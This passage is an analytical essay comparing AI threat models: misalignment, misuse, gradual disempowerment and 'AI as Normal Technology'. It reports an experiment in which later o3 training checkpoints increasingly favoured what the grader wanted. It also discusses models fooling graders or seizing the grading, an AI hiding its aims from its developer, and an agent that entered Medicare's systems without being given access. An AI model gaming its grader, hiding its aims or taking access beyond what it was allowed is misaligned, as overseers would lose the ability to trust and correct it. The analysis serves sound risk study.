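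Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

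This is direct evidence about how an AI's aims can go wrong, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about who uses AI or how widely. But it comes from a single run of an older model, and the models that companies sell do get safety training. It also shows a preference for pleasing the grader, which is different from a desire for power. A model that seeks a high score behaves well as long as the grader can tell good work from bad. It becomes dangerous if it can fool the grader, or if it decides that the surest way to a high score is to take control of the grading.

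Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, once gave a theoretical reason to expect such aims. The *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises him as arguing that the goals that survive training best are those useful in many settings. These include honesty and obedience, but also sounding persuasive, appearing productive and acquiring resources. On his account, developers can detect and train away the bad ones only while their oversight is good enough. The reviewers complain that Ngo doesn't clearly justify the order in which he expects this to happen.

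In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report on the lectures, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Højmark and colleagues' experiment supports that part of the warning. A takeover within three years would also require AI to become capable enough, get enough access and overcome whatever people did to stop it. "High risk" could mean 20 percent or 80, so the forecast will be hard to score if there has been no takeover by the end of 2029.

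### Misuse

Misuse requires a person or group that wants to do harm and is able to. The laboratory trials of novices tested part of the second condition but not the first. However, misuse needs very little uptake. If a billion people use a model and one in ten million of them would like to commit mass murder, about a hundred such people already have access to it. Whether any of them succeeds depends on skill, materials, persistence and what defenders do.

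In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by telling them to do something on their own. The agent then behaves much as it would if it had chosen a harmful aim itself, so the two cases differ only at the start. Ngo instead proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. He thinks defenders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

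His examples from technical work are convincing. A company that monitors its users for misuse needs much the same tools to monitor its AI. Detecting a hidden instruction that makes a model turn harmful is much the same problem as detecting a model that, without any such instruction, behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm.

Forecasts of AI harm depend a good deal on whether the harm begins with misuse or misalignment. To estimate misuse, an analyst has to count people with bad intentions and ask how many can get a suitable model. That count is no help in estimating misalignment, which depends on how developers trained the model. Every copy of a model has the same training, so a fault in one may be present in millions at once, whereas people with bad intentions mostly act separately.

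Ngo stresses that the right policy can reverse depending on who poses the danger. In his view, open models make the danger worse if it comes from terrorists, but might help if it comes from governments, which he thinks are behind most of the worst biological weapons, because governments will have powerful AI anyway and everyone else needs it for defence. Someone who forecasts capability perfectly but is wrong about where the danger comes from can therefore recommend the opposite of what is needed.

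### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual disempowerment* means that people lose influence step by step as institutions come to rely on AI instead of them. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could end in an existential catastrophe without any single transformative advance in AI or any openly hostile system. In their scenario, employers replace workers and managers with AI, AI-made material takes over more of the culture, and governments that no longer need people's work or taxes as much have less reason to listen to them.

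This argument depends almost entirely on uptake and response. Every step could be a sensible decision for whoever takes it, and misalignment in Carlsmith's sense isn't necessary. But the process has to go very far without anyone reversing it. If AI is impressive but spreads slowly, as it has in most businesses, that would delay the outcome by a long time.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the argument leaves out how people would respond. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedbacks between the economy, culture and politics, but in Jedlička's reading these only make the danger worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against changes they dislike. He adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is about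 to, and fear of advanced AI might likewise cause upheaval before the AI exists.

Even weak opposition could keep people from losing all their influence over decisions, though they might still lose most of it. Suppose that each year institutions hand over to AI 10 percent of the decisions people still make. After 20 years, people make about 12 percent of decisions, and their share keeps falling towards zero. If people also take back 3 percent of AI's decisions each year, their share settles at about 23 percent.

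Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete. But opposition may come too late, or competition may defeat it, because a company or country that refuses to use AI could lose out to one that uses it. Kulveit and colleagues don't think the outcome is inevitable either, since they want international coordination, regulation and research to prevent it.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

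The best-known reassuring argument also depends on the mechanism. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that capabilities may keep growing indefinitely, but they expect that making useful products, persuading people to adopt them and reorganising work around them will be slow. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines first.

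Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption further in risky areas. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Mistakes like this make hospitals cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution protects against misalignment. They argue that if a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked it to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get to run a factory.

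AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. The evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor on most of the economy, but it favours their critics on software, where companies have handed a great deal of work to AI within a couple of years.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that uptake is slow, the conclusions they draw from it are the weakest part of their argument. They write that risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and that the pace of research is therefore not directly relevant. Takeover from inside a company is an exception, because the developer is also the user and doesn't have to persuade anyone else to adopt the technology. Their paperclip robot must earn trust before anyone gives it access to important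 systems, but the agent that got into Medicare's systems did so without being given access. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, doesn't rely on slow adoption to limit misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Its optimism about misuse rests instead on the view that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do, if someone pays for the defences. It expects a rough transition for schools, hospitals and power grids, which are poorly protected now.

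### The arguments side by side

| Argument | Capability | Route | Uptake | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's power-seeking AI | AI beats the best people at tasks that bring power | The AI has unintended aims | Enough use to do $1 trillion of damage | People fail to correct it even then |
| Takeover from inside a company | AI can do much of AI research | The AI hides its aims from its developer | One company's reliance is enough | The company's checks fail |
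| Misuse by a person or small group | AI supplies skill they lack | Someone willing gets a model that will help | A few users are enough | Defences fail |
| Gradual disempowerment | No single breakthrough needed | Ordinary institutions pursue ordinary aims | Very wide and deep | Opposition is too weak or too late |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Capability may grow without limit | People keep control | Slow, except for misuse | Institutions and defences adapt in time |

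Evidence that AI spreads slowly therefore counts heavily against the argument for gradual disempowerment, somewhat against Carlsmith's takeover argument, and hardly at all against the arguments about misuse or takeover from inside a company. Evidence that developers can reliably control an AI's aims would greatly weaken both takeover arguments but barely affect the one for gradual disempowerment. Such control could even make misuse worse, because an AI that does exactly what its user wants will also help criminals unless its developer has trained it to refuse.

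All of the warnings fail if AI stops improving far short of the capabilities they require, but recent progress makes it unwise to count on that. The doubtful premises in most of the warnings are now about aims, use and response.

### Threat models and the two mistakes

Some published threat models treat the capability to cause harm as proof that harm will occur, or the failure of one route to harm as proof of safety. Others avoid both mistakes.

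The clearest example of leaving out people's response is a mathematical model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which Jedlička criticises. In the model, AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, but they say it "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. The model is reasonable as a study of what could happen if nobody interfered, but as a forecast it has the same gap as a casualty estimate that assumes nobody goes to a shelter.

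In one of Christiano's older scenarios, summarised in the *Threat Model Literature Review*, AI systems learn to seek influence, society comes to rely on them, and a shock then sets off a chain of failures that people can't stop. The reviewers ask why governments would not have regulated the most important systems by then, for instance by requiring that humans make military decisions. They also find it hard to judge how likely the chain of failures is, because Christiano doesn't say which systems people have automated.

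Ajeya Cotra's threat model is more explicit. She assumes that companies race to train powerful models, that a particular method of training with human feedback works well enough to produce them, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Because she states the weak precautions as an assumption, readers who disagree know what to change. The reviewers think some of her details are unnecessary, including the training method, because any method that produced a capable, creative planner would pose a similar threat. If they are right, showing only that companies use a different method would not rule out the danger.

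Rohin Shah tried to avoid that problem. He argued that any method likely to produce very advanced AI amounts to a huge search through possible programs for one that scores well, and that his conclusions hold for all such methods. An unexpected change in method is therefore much less likely to overturn his threat model, but the model depends more heavily on the claim that these methods are alike in the ways that matter for safety.

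*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reorganises Carlsmith's premises to consider the evidence for each separately. It distinguishes the claim that AI will develop aims that conflict with human ones from the claim that AI will seek power to achieve those aims. This distinction would have helped people interpret the experiment on reward-seeking, which is mostly evidence about the first claim.

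Models of risk pathways come closer to describing a mechanism. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces each of six catastrophic risks from a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, through an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capability, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin distinguishes capability from harm, noting that the same capability can serve medical research and may or may not lead to harm.

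The pathways are only example scenarios, so someone who blocks every step of one may wrongly conclude that the whole risk is gone. Chin partly guards against this by also describing each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional, whether a human or an AI causes it, and whether it comes from one agent or many interacting ones. Safeguards that suit a dimension apply to many pathways, including ones nobody has drawn.

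### Safeguards for one route or for many

How well a safeguard works when the forecast is wrong depends largely on how many routes to harm it covers. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of leading to harm, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent. If analysts thought of only one route and built a perfect defence against it, the other two would still leave a 19 percent chance of harm. A defence that halved the risk on all three would leave a 14 percent chance.

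Filters that refuse dangerous biology questions mostly defend against one route, in which someone without enough skill gets help from a company's own chatbot. They do little about a government laboratory, an open model or an AI that acts without a user. Screening orders for synthetic DNA covers more routes, because it catches a dangerous order whoever places it and whichever AI they used, but a well-equipped state could make its own DNA. Repairing hospital software protects hospitals from criminals, foreign governments and runaway AI agents, but does nothing about a pandemic.

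Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to spread such defences across society, which they call resilience. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous AI from most people by controlling who can build or release it. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI doesn't require a material as scarce as enriched uranium, and the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

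Their comparison slightly understates the value of the chokepoint. While controls on a model hold, they reduce the risk from every route that needs that model, including routes nobody has imagined, and resilience can't do that. But a single failure removes all of that protection at once. Access controls also do nothing about a misaligned AI inside a company that is allowed to have it, so the company also needs to monitor its own systems. Ngo points out that much of the same monitoring would also catch misuse by users or staff.

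Time is useful on almost every route if somebody uses it to prepare. The joint statement that Clark published says society may need the option to "buy time" for security and oversight, and that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect nonproliferation to gain a few months at most, and want those months used to build resilience. They admit this needs many agencies to pass laws, find money and work together, which the American federal government isn't known for doing well.
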